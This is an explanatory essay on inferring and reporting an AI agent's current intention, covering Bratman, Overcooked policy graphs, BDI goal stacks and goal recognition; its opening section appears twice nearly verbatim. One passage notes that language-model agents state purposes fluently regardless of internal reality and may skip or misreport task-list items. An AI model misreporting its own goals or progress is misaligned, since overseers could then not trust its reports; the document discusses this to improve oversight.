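# Answering "what do you want to do now?" for an AI agent, and checking the answer

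## What the question asks and what counts as a right answer

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over many steps. Some agents steer robots or cars, some play games, and some use a large language model that reasons in writing before each move. People who build, audit or work next to an agent often need to know what it is trying to do at a particular moment. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) phrases this as a question to the agent, "what do you want to do now?", and gives "deliver soup" as a sample answer.

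The soup comes from Overcooked-AI, a cooking game that researchers use to study cooperation. Two agents share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each time step, an agent can move one tile in one of four directions, stay put, or "interact" with whatever it is facing. Depending on what that is, the agent picks up an onion or a dish, sets an item down on a counter, drops an onion into a pot, scoops finished soup into a dish, or delivers the soup at the serving tile. A pot needs three onions and then 20 time steps to cook. Only deliveries earn points, and both agents get the points no matter which one delivers. The layout named Simple is cramped and has a single pot, so the agents get in each other's way. In Random 0, a counter separates the agents, and one has to pass onions and dishes across to the other.

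A *state* is the whole situation at one moment: where both agents stand, what they hold, and what is in the pots. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state, and P(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Many policies are learned in training rather than written by a person. A neural network that has learned to score points in Overcooked may contain nothing recognisable as the instruction "deliver soup", which is the main reason the question is hard.

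Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use *desire* to mean a candidate goal that the person asking puts forward. They write it as a set of states, S_d, and the action a_d that fulfils it in those states. For delivering soup, S_d contains every state in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving tile, and a_d is "interact". A desire is a guess, and the agent may not have it. An *intention* is narrower. It is a goal that the agent is now committed to and on its way to bringing about. The *reported intention* is the goal named in the answer, whoever or whatever produces that answer.

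A delivery robot makes a plainer example than a kitchen. It fetches parcels, carries them to a door, and sometimes leaves to recharge.

### Wanting and intending

In everyday English, "want" covers both desires and intentions. Suppose the robot is holding a parcel and its battery is low. Its goals include delivering the parcel and recharging, so a list of everything it "wants" would contain both, at this moment and at almost any other. That list would be correct but useless to someone standing in the robot's way who needs to know which way it will turn. So the question is only useful if "want" means "intend".

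The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention on this difference. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) writes that he might rationally desire both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. Intending both would be irrational. His reason is that intentions are parts of plans, which people make to coordinate what they do over time, and a plan cannot serve that purpose if nobody could carry out all of it.

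Intentions also persist and shape later thinking. Bratman (2017) argues in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that prior plans settle practical issues, pose problems about how to carry them out, filter the possible solutions and guide action. Once the robot has settled on the delivery, it still has to choose a route, but it no longer considers detours that would make the delivery impossible.

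Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned part of this theory into formal logic. They specify how committed an agent is by stating when it may drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise two grades of commitment from that work. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps its goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. An agent with "relativized" commitment can also drop the goal when the reason for it no longer holds. If an order is cancelled while a robot is taking it to the door, a robot with relativized commitment can turn back, while a fanatically committed one keeps going.

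In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng et al. (2023) tested whether commitment adds anything to strong desire. They had people play navigation games with two equally desirable destinations and compared their moves with those of a purely desire-driven agent. Across four experiments, they found three signatures of commitment that only the humans showed, including what they call "goal perseverance". An agent can therefore act sensibly on its desires without the kind of commitment that people display. For a machine, "intention" can have a strong reading, that the agent holds a goal and has conditions for dropping it, or a weak one, that its behaviour is currently bringing the goal about, whatever is happening inside it. An outsider who can only watch an opaque trained network can usually establish only the weak one.

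Even the weak reading has awkward cases. Bratman describes an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, guiding a missile at a target in each. The machines are linked so that hitting both targets is impossible, and the player knows this. Trying for both is still reasonable, because it raises the chance of hitting one. But the player cannot rationally intend to hit the first target while also intending to hit the second. Since the two cases are symmetrical, Bratman concludes that the player intends neither, even if the player hits one target and does so intentionally. Someone watching the player's hands would have attributed both intentions to the player. Some behaviour serves two incompatible goals equally well for a while, and during that time the honest answer is that the agent wants one of the two.

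An agent can have several compatible goals at once. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a self-driving car that is changing lanes and keeping safe at the same time, until another vehicle cuts in and the car brakes. Before the other vehicle cuts in, a complete answer includes both goals. Montese observes that current methods for explaining agents by their purposes assume a single goal, or pick the most probable from a set, so they tend to miss such combinations.

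Bratman separates a present-directed intention (to start the car now) from a future-directed one (to start it later today), and he thinks we should understand the future-directed kind first. In the question put to an agent, "now" refers to when the agent has the intention, which it can fulfil many steps later. For example, an Overcooked agent can intend to deliver a soup while it is still fetching the dish, so answering "move left" would take "now" too literally.

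### What, how and why

It is easy to confuse "what do you want to do now?" with "how will you do it?" and "why this action?". *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the same method, gives the example of an agent that holds a dish and faces a pot of finished soup. The agent intends to deliver soup. It will do so by scooping the soup, stepping right, stepping down and handing it over. It interacts with the pot now because that makes the delivery more likely.

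Any of the three answers can be wrong while the others are right. The agent may be heading for the serving tile, but the predicted route may be wrong because its partner has stepped in the way. A single odd move may have no purpose even when the goal for that stretch of play is clear, since agents that learned by trial and error sometimes retain some random behavior from exploration.

"Why" is also ambiguous, because an answer can give either the conditions that led to an action or its purpose. If you ask a cook why she put the pot on the hob, she could truthfully say that the pot was full of water and the hob was free, but that would be baffling. She would more likely say that she is making pasta. Much earlier work on explaining agents produced explanations that gave only the conditions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues quote a robot's explanation that it moved north because it was south of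 the delivery area and had the part, which leaves the listener to supply the purpose.

The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied which explanations people give for each other's behaviour. As Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report his findings, explanations of intentional action come in three modes:

- Reason explanations give the goal and how the action serves it, often with a relevant belief or an outcome the person wished to avoid. They make up about three in four cases.
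- Causal-history explanations go back to where the reasons came from. For the robot, this might be that its engineers penalised flat batteries during training.
- Enabling-factor explanations account for how the action succeeded, for instance because someone had left the door open.

"What do you want to do now?" asks for only the core of a reason explanation. A person who intends something also believes it can be done, and the answer "deliver soup" leaves that belief unstated. A follow-up "how?" elicits it.

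### How people explain a self-driving car

Malle's proportions describe people talking about people. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024; presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2025) studied whether the habit carries over to machines in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They animated 14 traffic scenes viewed from above, each 5 to 15 seconds long, with one car coloured blue. In one scene, the blue car is passing a row of parked vehicles when a ball rolls into the road. The car brakes sharply, and a child comes out from behind a truck.

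In the first study, 54 people each watched seven scenes. For each scene, they learned the blue car's destination and then responded to four prompts in their own words. They gave a plain description, then explained why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal (purpose), how the scene influenced it (mechanism), and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (counterfactual). Half the participants read that the car was self-driving, and the rest read only "car". In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 responses that were more than descriptions. Each rater saw one scene and 13 explanations of it. Among other things, they judged how far each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, how satisfying and complete it was, and whether it helped them judge when to trust the car.

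Raters scored responses to the purpose and mechanism prompts slightly but reliably higher in quality than responses to the counterfactual prompt (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10, respectively). Asking people for a purpose therefore got no better explanations than asking them for a mechanism. Whichever prompt had elicited the text, the amount of goal talk predicted both quality and trust better than any other feature that raters judged. Writers also mentioned purposes unprompted, using wording such as "in order to" or "wait to" in 138 of 361 plain descriptions (38%).

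Whether the writer believed the car was self-driving or human-driven made no detectable difference to the explanation's rated quality or the amount of goal talk. This comparison is limited because the rating questions in the second study described the car as self-driving to everyone. A bigger limitation here is that the raters judged whether an explanation satisfied them, and a false explanation can be satisfying. The study is good evidence that people like to hear about a machine's goals and find such talk natural, but it doesn't test whether they get the goals right.

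### True of the agent, and usable by the person asking

A right answer must therefore be true of the agent, and the asker must be able to use it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the first requirement reliability and the second interpretability. They connect both with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, under which a remark should be truthful and clear, as well as concise and relevant. Reliability depends only on the source of the answer, while interpretability also depends on the listener.

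Accuracy and usefulness conflict. A detailed breakdown of the agent's code is as accurate as an explanation gets, but hardly anyone could use it, while a simple story that anyone can follow may mislead them. Wording a goal involves the same conflict on a smaller scale. "The robot is doing what its training rewarded" is safe to say at nearly any moment but helps nobody, whereas "It is taking the parcel to the door" is helpful but can be wrong. Similarly, a system that answers only when the evidence is strong will be right more often but will also leave the asker without an answer more often. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the asker a setting that controls this trade-off.

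Whether an answer is usable depends on why the person is asking. Someone sharing a corridor with the robot needs to know where it is going, while an engineer looking for a fault may need to know that it keeps setting off for the charger with a full battery. An explanation is also useless to a listener who doesn't understand the features it refers to. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues address this by having the asker write the candidate goals, so that any answer is in the asker's own terms. This is sensible, but it means the answer can only name a goal that somebody thought of. If the robot is circling because of a broken sensor, "deliver" and "recharge" are both wrong, and a system that must choose between them will give a plausible but wrong answer.

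Bratman notes that his intention to start his car does not guarantee that he starts it. Similarly, if the robot sets off for the door and finds it locked, "deliver the parcel" may still have been the right answer. If the robot drifts past the door by accident and drops the parcel there, that doesn't make the answer right. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether an answer was right, and a long run of outcomes is much better evidence.

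### Whether a machine can have intentions at all

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the usual defence of talking as if machines have intentions, which some people deny they have. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat a complex system as having beliefs, desires and intentions because this makes its behaviour easier to describe and predict. Gyevnar and colleagues explain why this tends to work. If a woman intends to drive home and her usual road is closed, she takes another, so anyone who knows her goal can predict where she will end up without knowing the route. We can take this stance towards a robot without first finding a goal inside it.

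One objection in principle is that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions because they lack consciousness and subjective experience. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), a preprint that shares several authors with the work on Overcooked, states this flatly, but still argues for attributing intentions to AI systems because doing so helps people understand and predict them. The premise is open to dispute. Cohen and Levesque characterise intention by what an agent does with its goals and when it gives them up, without reference to experience. By their account, a fairly simple program with a stored goal and a rule for dropping it would have intentions.

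The practical objection seems to me the more serious one for anyone who has to rely on an answer.

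## What the question asks and what counts as a right answer

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over many steps. Some agents steer robots or cars, some play games, and some act through a large language model that reasons in writing before each move. People who build, audit or work alongside an agent often need to know what it is trying to do at a particular moment. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) expresses this need as a question to the agent, "what do you want to do now?", and gives "deliver soup" as a sample answer.

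The soup comes from Overcooked-AI, a cooking game that researchers use to study cooperation. Two agents share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each time step, an agent can move one tile in any of four directions, stay put, or "interact" with whatever it is facing. Depending on what that is, the agent picks up an onion or a dish, sets an item down on a counter, drops an onion into a pot, scoops finished soup into a dish, or delivers the soup at the serving tile. A pot needs three onions and then 20 time steps to cook. Only delivering soup earns points, and both agents get them no matter which one delivers it. One kitchen, named Simple, is cramped and has a single pot, so the agents get in each other's way. In another, Random 0, a counter separates the agents, and one has to pass onions and dishes across to the other.

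A *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where both agents stand, what they hold and what is in the pots. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state, and P(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Many policies come from training rather than from a programmer. The question is hard mostly because a neural network that has learned to score points in Overcooked may contain nothing that a reader would recognise as the instruction "deliver soup".

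Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use *desire* to mean a candidate goal that the person asking proposes. They write it as a set of states, S_d, and the action a_d that fulfils it in those states. For delivering soup, S_d contains every state in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving tile, and a_d is "interact". A desire is a guess, and the agent may not have it. *Intention* is narrower and means a goal that the agent is now committed to and on its way to achieving. The *reported intention* is the goal named in the answer, whoever or whatever produces the answer.

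A delivery robot makes a plainer example than a kitchen. It fetches parcels, carries them to a door, and sometimes leaves to recharge.

### Wanting and intending

In everyday English, "want" covers both desires and intentions, although people do tell the two apart, and Malle and Knobe (2001) set out to describe how adults do so. Suppose the robot is holding a parcel and its battery is low. Its goals include delivering and recharging, so a list of everything it "wants" would contain both at almost any moment. The list would be correct but useless to someone standing in the robot's way who needs to know which way it will turn. The question is therefore useful only if "want" means "intend".

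Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, makes this difference part of a theory of intention. He writes that he might rationally desire to play basketball today and also desire to finish a paper today, while knowing that he cannot do both. He argues that intending both would be irrational, because intentions are parts of plans. People make plans to coordinate what they do over time, and a plan can't serve that purpose if nobody could carry it out as a whole.

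Intentions also persist and shape later thinking. According to *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017), prior plans settle practical questions, raise the problem of how to carry them out, limit which solutions are considered, and guide action. Once the robot has decided to make the delivery, it still has to choose a route, and it rules out any detour that would make the delivery impossible.

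Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned part of this theory into formal logic. They define how committed an agent is by when it may drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, summarise two grades of commitment from that work. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps its goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. An agent with "relativized" commitment can also drop the goal when the reason for it no longer holds. For example, a robot with relativized commitment turns back if someone cancels the order, while a fanatically committed one carries on towards the door.

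Cheng et al. (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether commitment adds anything to strong desire. They had people play navigation games with two equally desirable destinations, and looked for moves that a purely desire-driven agent would not make. Across four experiments, they found three signatures of commitment that only the humans showed, including one they call "goal perseverance". An agent can therefore act on its desires without the kind of commitment that people show. For machines, then, "intention" can have a strong or a weak meaning. In the strong sense, the agent holds a goal and has conditions for dropping it. In the weak sense, its behaviour is currently bringing the goal about, whatever is going on inside. An outsider who can only watch an opaque trained network can usually establish only the weak sense.

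Even the weak reading has awkward cases, such as one from Bratman. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, guiding a missile at a target in each. The games are linked so that the player cannot hit both targets, and the player knows this. Trying for both is still reasonable, because it raises the chance of hitting one. But the player cannot rationally intend to hit the first target and also intend to hit the second. Since the two cases are symmetrical, the player intends neither, even if one shot lands and counts as intentional. Someone watching the player's hands would conclude that the player had both intentions. Some behaviour serves two incompatible goals equally well for a while, and during that time the honest answer is "one of these two".

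An agent can have several compatible goals at once. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a self-driving car that is both changing lanes and keeping safe, until another vehicle cuts in and the car brakes. Until then, a complete answer includes both goals. Methods that explain agents by their purposes tend to leave one out because, as Montese observes, they assume a single goal or pick the most probable one from a set.

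The word "now" in the question refers to when the agent has the intention, which it may fulfil many steps later. For example, an Overcooked agent may intend to deliver a soup while it is still fetching the dish for it, so answering "move left" would take "now" too literally. Bratman separates a present-directed intention (to start the car now) from a future-directed one (to start it later today), and he thinks we should understand the future-directed kind first.

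### What, how and why

The question "what do you want to do now?" is easy to confuse with "how will you do it?" and "why this action?". *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the same method, gives the example of an agent that holds a dish and faces a pot of finished soup. The answer to "what" is that the agent intends to deliver soup. The answer to "how" is that it will scoop the soup, step right, step down and hand it over. The answer to "why" is that interacting with the pot now makes the delivery more likely.

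Any of the three answers can be wrong even when the others are right. The agent may be heading for the serving tile, but the predicted route may be wrong because its partner has stepped in the way. A single odd move may have no purpose even when the goal for that stretch of play is clear, because agents that learned by trial and error sometimes still explore at random.

"Why" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the conditions under which someone acts or to their purpose. If you ask a cook why she put the pot on the hob, she could truthfully reply that the pot was full of water and the hob was free, but you would be baffled. She would more likely say she was making pasta. Much of the earlier work on explaining agents gave the conditions and left out the purpose. For example, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues cite an explanation that a robot moved north because it was south of the delivery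 area and had the part. The listener has to work out the purpose of the move.

The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied which explanations people give for each other's behaviour. As Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report his findings, explanations of intentional action come in three modes:

- Reason explanations give the goal and how the action serves it, often with a relevant belief or an outcome the person wished to avoid. They make up about three in four cases.
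- Causal-history explanations go back to where the reasons came from. For the robot, this might be that its engineers penalised flat batteries during training.
- Enabling-factor explanations account for how the action succeeded, for instance because someone had left the door open.

"What do you want to do now?" is a request for the core of a reason explanation. A person who intends to do something also believes it is possible, but the answer "deliver soup" states only the intention. Asking "how?" next elicits the belief.

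### How people explain a self-driving car

Malle's proportions describe how people talk about people. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2025, examines whether people talk about machines the same way. The researchers animated 14 traffic scenes from above, each lasting 5 to 15 seconds, with one car coloured blue. In one scene, the blue car is passing a row of parked vehicles when a ball rolls into the road. The car brakes sharply, and a child comes out from behind a truck.

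In the first study, 54 people each watched seven scenes. They learned the blue car's destination and then responded to four prompts in their own words. One prompt asked for a plain description. The others asked why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal (purpose), how the scene influenced it (mechanism), and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (counterfactual). Half the participants read that the car was self-driving, and the rest read only "car". In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 responses to the last three prompts. Each rater saw one scene and 13 explanations of it. Among other things, they rated how far each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, how satisfying and complete it was, and whether it helped them judge when to trust the car.

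Responses to the purpose and mechanism prompts were rated slightly but reliably higher in quality than responses to the counterfactual prompt (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10, respectively). Asking people for a purpose therefore got no better explanations than asking them for a mechanism. Of all the features that raters judged, the amount of goal talk best predicted both rated quality and trust, whichever prompt the writer had answered. Writers also mentioned purposes without being asked to, with 138 of 361 plain descriptions (38%) containing wording such as "in order to" or "wait to".

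Explanations showed no detectable difference in rated quality or amount of goal talk between writers who believed the car was self-driving and those who believed a human was driving. This comparison is limited because the rating questions in the second study called the car self-driving for everyone. A bigger limitation is that the raters judged whether an explanation satisfied them, and a false explanation can be satisfying. Gyevnar and colleagues have good evidence that people like to hear about a machine's goals and find such talk natural, but this doesn't show whether people get the goals right.

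### True of the agent, and usable by the person asking

A right answer must therefore be true of the agent and usable by the asker. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the first requirement reliability and the second interpretability. They connect both with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, under which a remark should be truthful and clear, as well as concise and relevant. Reliability depends only on the source of the answer, while interpretability depends on the listener.

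There is a trade-off between how accurate an answer is and how useful it is to the asker. A detailed breakdown of the agent's code is as accurate as an explanation gets, but hardly anyone could use it. A simple story is easy to follow but may mislead. The same trade-off affects how a goal is worded, on a smaller scale. "The robot is doing what its training rewarded" is safe to say at nearly any moment but helps nobody, while "It is taking the parcel to the door" helps but can be wrong. A system that answers only when the evidence is strong will be right more often, but it will also leave more questions unanswered. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the asker a setting that controls this trade-off.

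Whether an answer is usable depends on its purpose. Someone sharing a corridor with the robot needs to know where it is going, while an engineer looking for a fault may need to know that it keeps setting off for the charger with a full battery. An explanation is also useless to a listener who does not understand the features it refers to. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have the asker write the candidate goals, so that any answer is in the asker's own terms. This is sensible, but the answer can only name a goal the asker thought of. If the robot is circling because of a broken sensor, a system that must choose between "deliver" and "recharge" will give a plausible but wrong answer.

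What the robot ends up doing does not settle whether its answer was true. Bratman notes that his intention to start his car does not guarantee that he starts it. If the robot sets off for the door and finds it locked, "deliver the parcel" may still have been the right answer. If it drifts past the door and drops the parcel there by accident, that does not make the answer right. A single outcome is weak evidence either way, and a long run of outcomes is much better.

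### Whether a machine can have intentions at all

The usual defence of talking about a machine's intentions is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a complex system as having beliefs, desires and intentions because doing so makes its behaviour easier to describe and predict. Some people would reject the question of what a machine wants to do because they think a machine intends nothing, but one can take this stance towards a robot without first finding a goal inside it. Gyevnar and colleagues explain why the stance tends to work. A driver who intends to go home will take another road if the usual one is closed, so anyone who knows the goal can predict where the driver will end up without knowing the route.

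One objection of principle is that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions because they lack consciousness and subjective experience. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), a preprint that shares several authors with the work on Overcooked, states this outright, but argues for attributing intentions to AI systems anyway because doing so helps people understand and predict them. The premise is open to dispute. Cohen and Levesque characterise intention by how an agent balances its beliefs, goals and actions and when it gives a goal up, without reference to experience. By that standard, a fairly simple program with a stored goal and a rule for dropping it might well have intentions.

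The practical objection is more serious for anyone who has to rely on an answer. In an example from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, a cleaning robot stops cleaning and goes away. An observer concludes that its battery is low and it has gone to recharge, because that would make sense to a person. The researchers warn that such guesses may be inaccurate and that people who make them risk self-deception and harm. An agent may have no explicit intentions to find, and a guess based on a handful of sightings is only anecdotal evidence. Participants readily ascribed purposes to an animated blue car, which somewhat strengthens the warning.

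They reply by making the guess testable. The observer writes down the goal as a condition and an action that anyone could check, then counts, over many runs, how often the agent takes that action when it has the chance. Some guesses fail this test. In a kitchen whose two halves are cut off from each other, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found a trained agent that often put onions into pots but never delivered soup when it could. The natural guess, "deliver soup", was therefore false of that agent, even though nothing else scores in the game.

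This seems to answer the practical objection adequately but not to address the objection of principle. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues more or less concede this. They write that the attribution may not be right from a formal perspective, and they propose judging it by whether it is useful, reliable and interpretable. The problem is harder with agents built on language models, because such an agent will state its purpose fluently whether or not anything inside the agent corresponds to the words. Montese leaves open whether reliable explanations of an artificial agent's behaviour are always possible.

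An answer can come from five sources. Some agents store their current goal in memory, where anyone with access can look it up. An observer who knows the surroundings and the possible goals can use a planner, a program that works out sequences of actions, to find the goal that best fits the agent's moves so far. Someone who has only logs of past behaviour can build a policy graph, a statistical model of what the agent does in each kind of situation, and compute which goal the agent is likely to fulfil from its current situation. A researcher who can see inside a neural network can train a probe, a small classifier, to read the goal from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Finally, a person can ask a language-model agent directly.

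## Reading a stored goal, or inferring one with a planner

The question is easiest to answer when the agent stores its current goal and the asker can read its memory, or when the asker can't see inside the agent but knows the rules of its environment and can list the goals it might have.

### The goal stack of a BDI agent

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps its picture of the world, its goals and its current plans as separate entries in memory. The design follows Bratman's view that intentions are parts of plans. A programmer writes a library of plans and attaches to each one the goal it serves and the conditions under which it applies. The agent then repeats a short cycle. For the delivery robot, one pass might go like this:

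1. The robot updates its beliefs from its sensors and messages. It records that parcel 12 is on its tray, that the battery is at 60% and that the lift is working.
2. It chooses a goal. At 60% the battery can wait, so the robot chooses to deliver parcel 12.
3. It looks in the library for a plan that serves this goal and fits its beliefs. It adopts "reach the lift, ride to the second floor, go to the door, hand over the parcel".
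4. It starts on the first step. The motors can't execute "reach the lift" as a single command, so the robot treats it as a sub-goal, finds a plan for it and pushes that plan on top of the delivery plan. The new plan begins with "drive to the junction", which the motors can execute.

When the robot reaches the lift, it removes the finished plan and resumes the one underneath. Programmers call the pile of half-finished plans a stack, and the stack is the agent's intention. Answering "what do you want to do now?" is then a matter of printing an entry. (In writing about BDI agents, a "desire" is a goal in the agent's own memory, whereas Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the word for a guess by the asker.)

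A robot with several jobs has several stacks and typically works on one of them per cycle, so its software should record which stack each action came from. Otherwise, the answer lists everything the robot has committed to doing without showing which item led to its current action.

Every entry in the active stack is a correct answer, so someone has to choose how specific the answer should be. "Deliver parcel 12" stays true for the whole trip, while "reach the lift" is true for perhaps half a minute and becomes false if the lift breaks down and the robot takes the ramp. A reasonable rule is to start with the most general entry and get more specific until the asker has enough information to make their decision. The person expecting the parcel needs only "deliver parcel 12", but a cleaner whose trolley is blocking the lift needs "reach the lift". Hardly anyone but an engineer needs "drive to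 the junction".

### Which stored entries people want to hear

*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues) describes a mechanism that explains a BDI agent's actions using its stored entries. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) tested which entries people prefer in an explanation. They asked respondents to imagine a phone assistant called SAM that acts without being told to. The user normally walks or cycles home, but one day SAM announces that it has just bought a bus ticket, and the user presses a "please explain" button.

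SAM's explanation could draw on four elements. The first was a belief that no bicycle was available, and the second was a desire to let the user catch the bus. The third, a link, connected one action to the next (SAM had to buy the ticket so that the user could take the bus). The fourth, a valuing, gave the reason for preferring one option to another. In this case, the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user. The 74 people who completed the survey rated and ranked five explanations that combined these elements in different ways.

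Respondents liked the combination of beliefs and valuings best. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that a respondent would prefer an explanation by about 11. Beliefs multiplied the odds by about 2.3 and desires by about 1.7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Including a link cut the odds by about two thirds, but the only explanation with a link was also the longest, so respondents may have disliked its length. Of the two least popular explanations, one contained only beliefs and the other contained beliefs and a desire.

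People may still care about an agent's goal despite this result. SAM's user already knew about the bus ticket, so "I desire to allow you to catch the bus" added almost nothing. The user was puzzled about why SAM had chosen the bus over walking, and only the valuing explained that. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor may have no idea what it is doing, so its goal could be more informative. The survey also covered only one imaginary scenario, and it measured which explanations people liked, not whether they understood SAM any better. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) has since examined explanations that compare the chosen action with an alternative.

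### Saying the most informative part first

How informative an answer is depends on what the listener already knows. *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (Persiani, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a passenger to the office and turns off the main road to avoid a traffic jam. "I am going to the office" is true, but the passenger already knows that, so the new route is the part worth mentioning.

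Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, turn this idea into a calculation. The robot has two models with the same structure. One contains its own beliefs, goal and plan, and the other is its estimate of what the listener thinks these are. The robot looks for the statement that would bring the listener's model closest to its own. The information gain of a statement o is

gain(o) = log P(o | true plan) − log [average of P(o | plan) over the plans the listener considers possible],

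where the probabilities come from the listener's model. Suppose a listener thinks the robot is equally likely to be delivering a parcel, recharging or fetching another parcel. To keep the sum simple, let each probability be 1 if the plan includes the stated action and 0 if it doesn't. All three plans include "I will drive along the corridor", so the average is 1 and the gain is zero. Only one plan includes "I will hand over the parcel at the door", so the average is 1/3 and the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. An action outside the robot's plan has a gain of minus infinity, so the robot never mentions it.

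To choose several actions, the algorithm scores every combination of that size from the plan and states the best one in plan order. The amount of computation grows quickly. For example, choosing five actions from a 35-step plan means scoring 324,632 combinations.

In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) tested the method with 10 participants, who each worked through 12 scenarios. Participants saw a picture of a warehouse with three exits and coloured objects in two rooms. The robot intended to collect two of the objects and leave by one exit. It revealed its plan one action at a time, and after each action participants picked one of three possible goals or answered "don't know". Depending on the scenario, the robot listed its actions from first to last, from last to first, or in order of information gain.

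When the robot revealed its actions in information-gain order, 85% of predictions were correct after a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. Reaching 85% took half the plan in last-to-first order and almost all of it in first-to-last order. In one scenario, the information-gain order began with "I will grab a red circle", followed by the blue cube and the exit door, while the first-to-last order began with "I will navigate to the central corridor."

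The result is less surprising than it sounds, because participants were asked to name the goal, and a robot using the informative order states it almost outright. The sample was also small, at ten people. But the study does show that narrating a plan from the beginning is a poor way to tell someone what a robot is after, even though it seems natural and earlier systems often did it. When Persiani and Hellström ran the method on standard planning problems, last-to-first order was on average just as informative for the first tenth of the plan. A robot that can't do the full calculation could therefore start with its final step, which may be good enough.

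The calculation also relies on the listener reasoning about the robot roughly as the robot's model describes, and on the robot following the plan in its memory.

### When the stored goal is wrong

A stored goal can be stale. If the robot hands over parcel 12 but the network loses the recipient's confirmation, "Deliver parcel 12" stays in memory. The copy that people see can also lag behind the stored goal. A dashboard that refreshes every 30 seconds may still show a delivery that the robot abandoned 20 seconds ago.

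Another part of the system may be driving the robot. Many robots have a safety controller that can override the planning software. If the controller takes over at 10% battery and steers for the charger, the stack may still contain "deliver parcel 12". The planning software does have that goal, but anyone who uses it to predict where the robot is going will be wrong.

Engineers can catch this by logging which component issued each command. If the safety controller issued the last twenty commands, the answer should come from that controller. Engineers can also change the stored goal in a test and see whether the robot behaves differently. If it doesn't, that goal isn't controlling its behaviour. In both checks, they shouldn't rely on a goal's name, because a programmer can label a plan "deliver" when it takes parcels to the wrong door.

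The software around a language-model agent often keeps a task list with one item marked as in progress, which resembles a goal stack. A BDI agent's program executes the next step of its stored plan, so the plan directly determines the action. But a task list usually affects a language model only as text in its input, alongside the user's request and earlier results. The model can skip an item, do something that isn't on the list, or finish an item without ticking it off. The model usually writes the list too, so the list has the same weaknesses as the agent's other statements about itself.

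Such a list can still help the user. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) reports a user study of a spreadsheet agent that can display its plan in a separate pane. The researchers recorded whether people stated each requirement unprompted, in reply to a question from the agent, after seeing a plan, or only after the agent had edited the workbook. A requirement that comes up at the planning stage prevents a wrong edit. Someone still has to check whether the agent's next edit follows the plan.

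### Working back from moves to a goal

A closed agent offers no stack to read. If the asker knows what each action does and what it costs, however, the agent's moves are evidence about its goal. Researchers call the task goal recognition. The usual method starts with a list of candidate goals and applies Bayes' rule to each:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / [sum of the same product over all the listed goals].

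P(G) is the prior, the probability of goal G before the observer sees any moves. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed moves O if the agent has goal G. The result, P(G | O), is the posterior, the probability of goal G given those moves.

The likelihood is the hard part. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people estimate it by assuming others act more or less rationally. A planner starts with a goal and finds actions that achieve it efficiently. An observer can reason in the other direction, from the observed actions to the goal that would make them sensible. The paper compared this account with people's judgements about simple animated figures moving towards possible destinations.

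Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to do the calculation with ordinary planning software. For each goal, the observer runs the planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed moves, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. Let Δ be the cost of the plan without the moves minus the cost of the plan with them. The likelihood is

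P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

If including the moves lowers the cost of reaching the goal, Δ is positive and the likelihood is above one half. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to prefer lower-cost plans. At β = 0, cost has no effect and every likelihood is one half.

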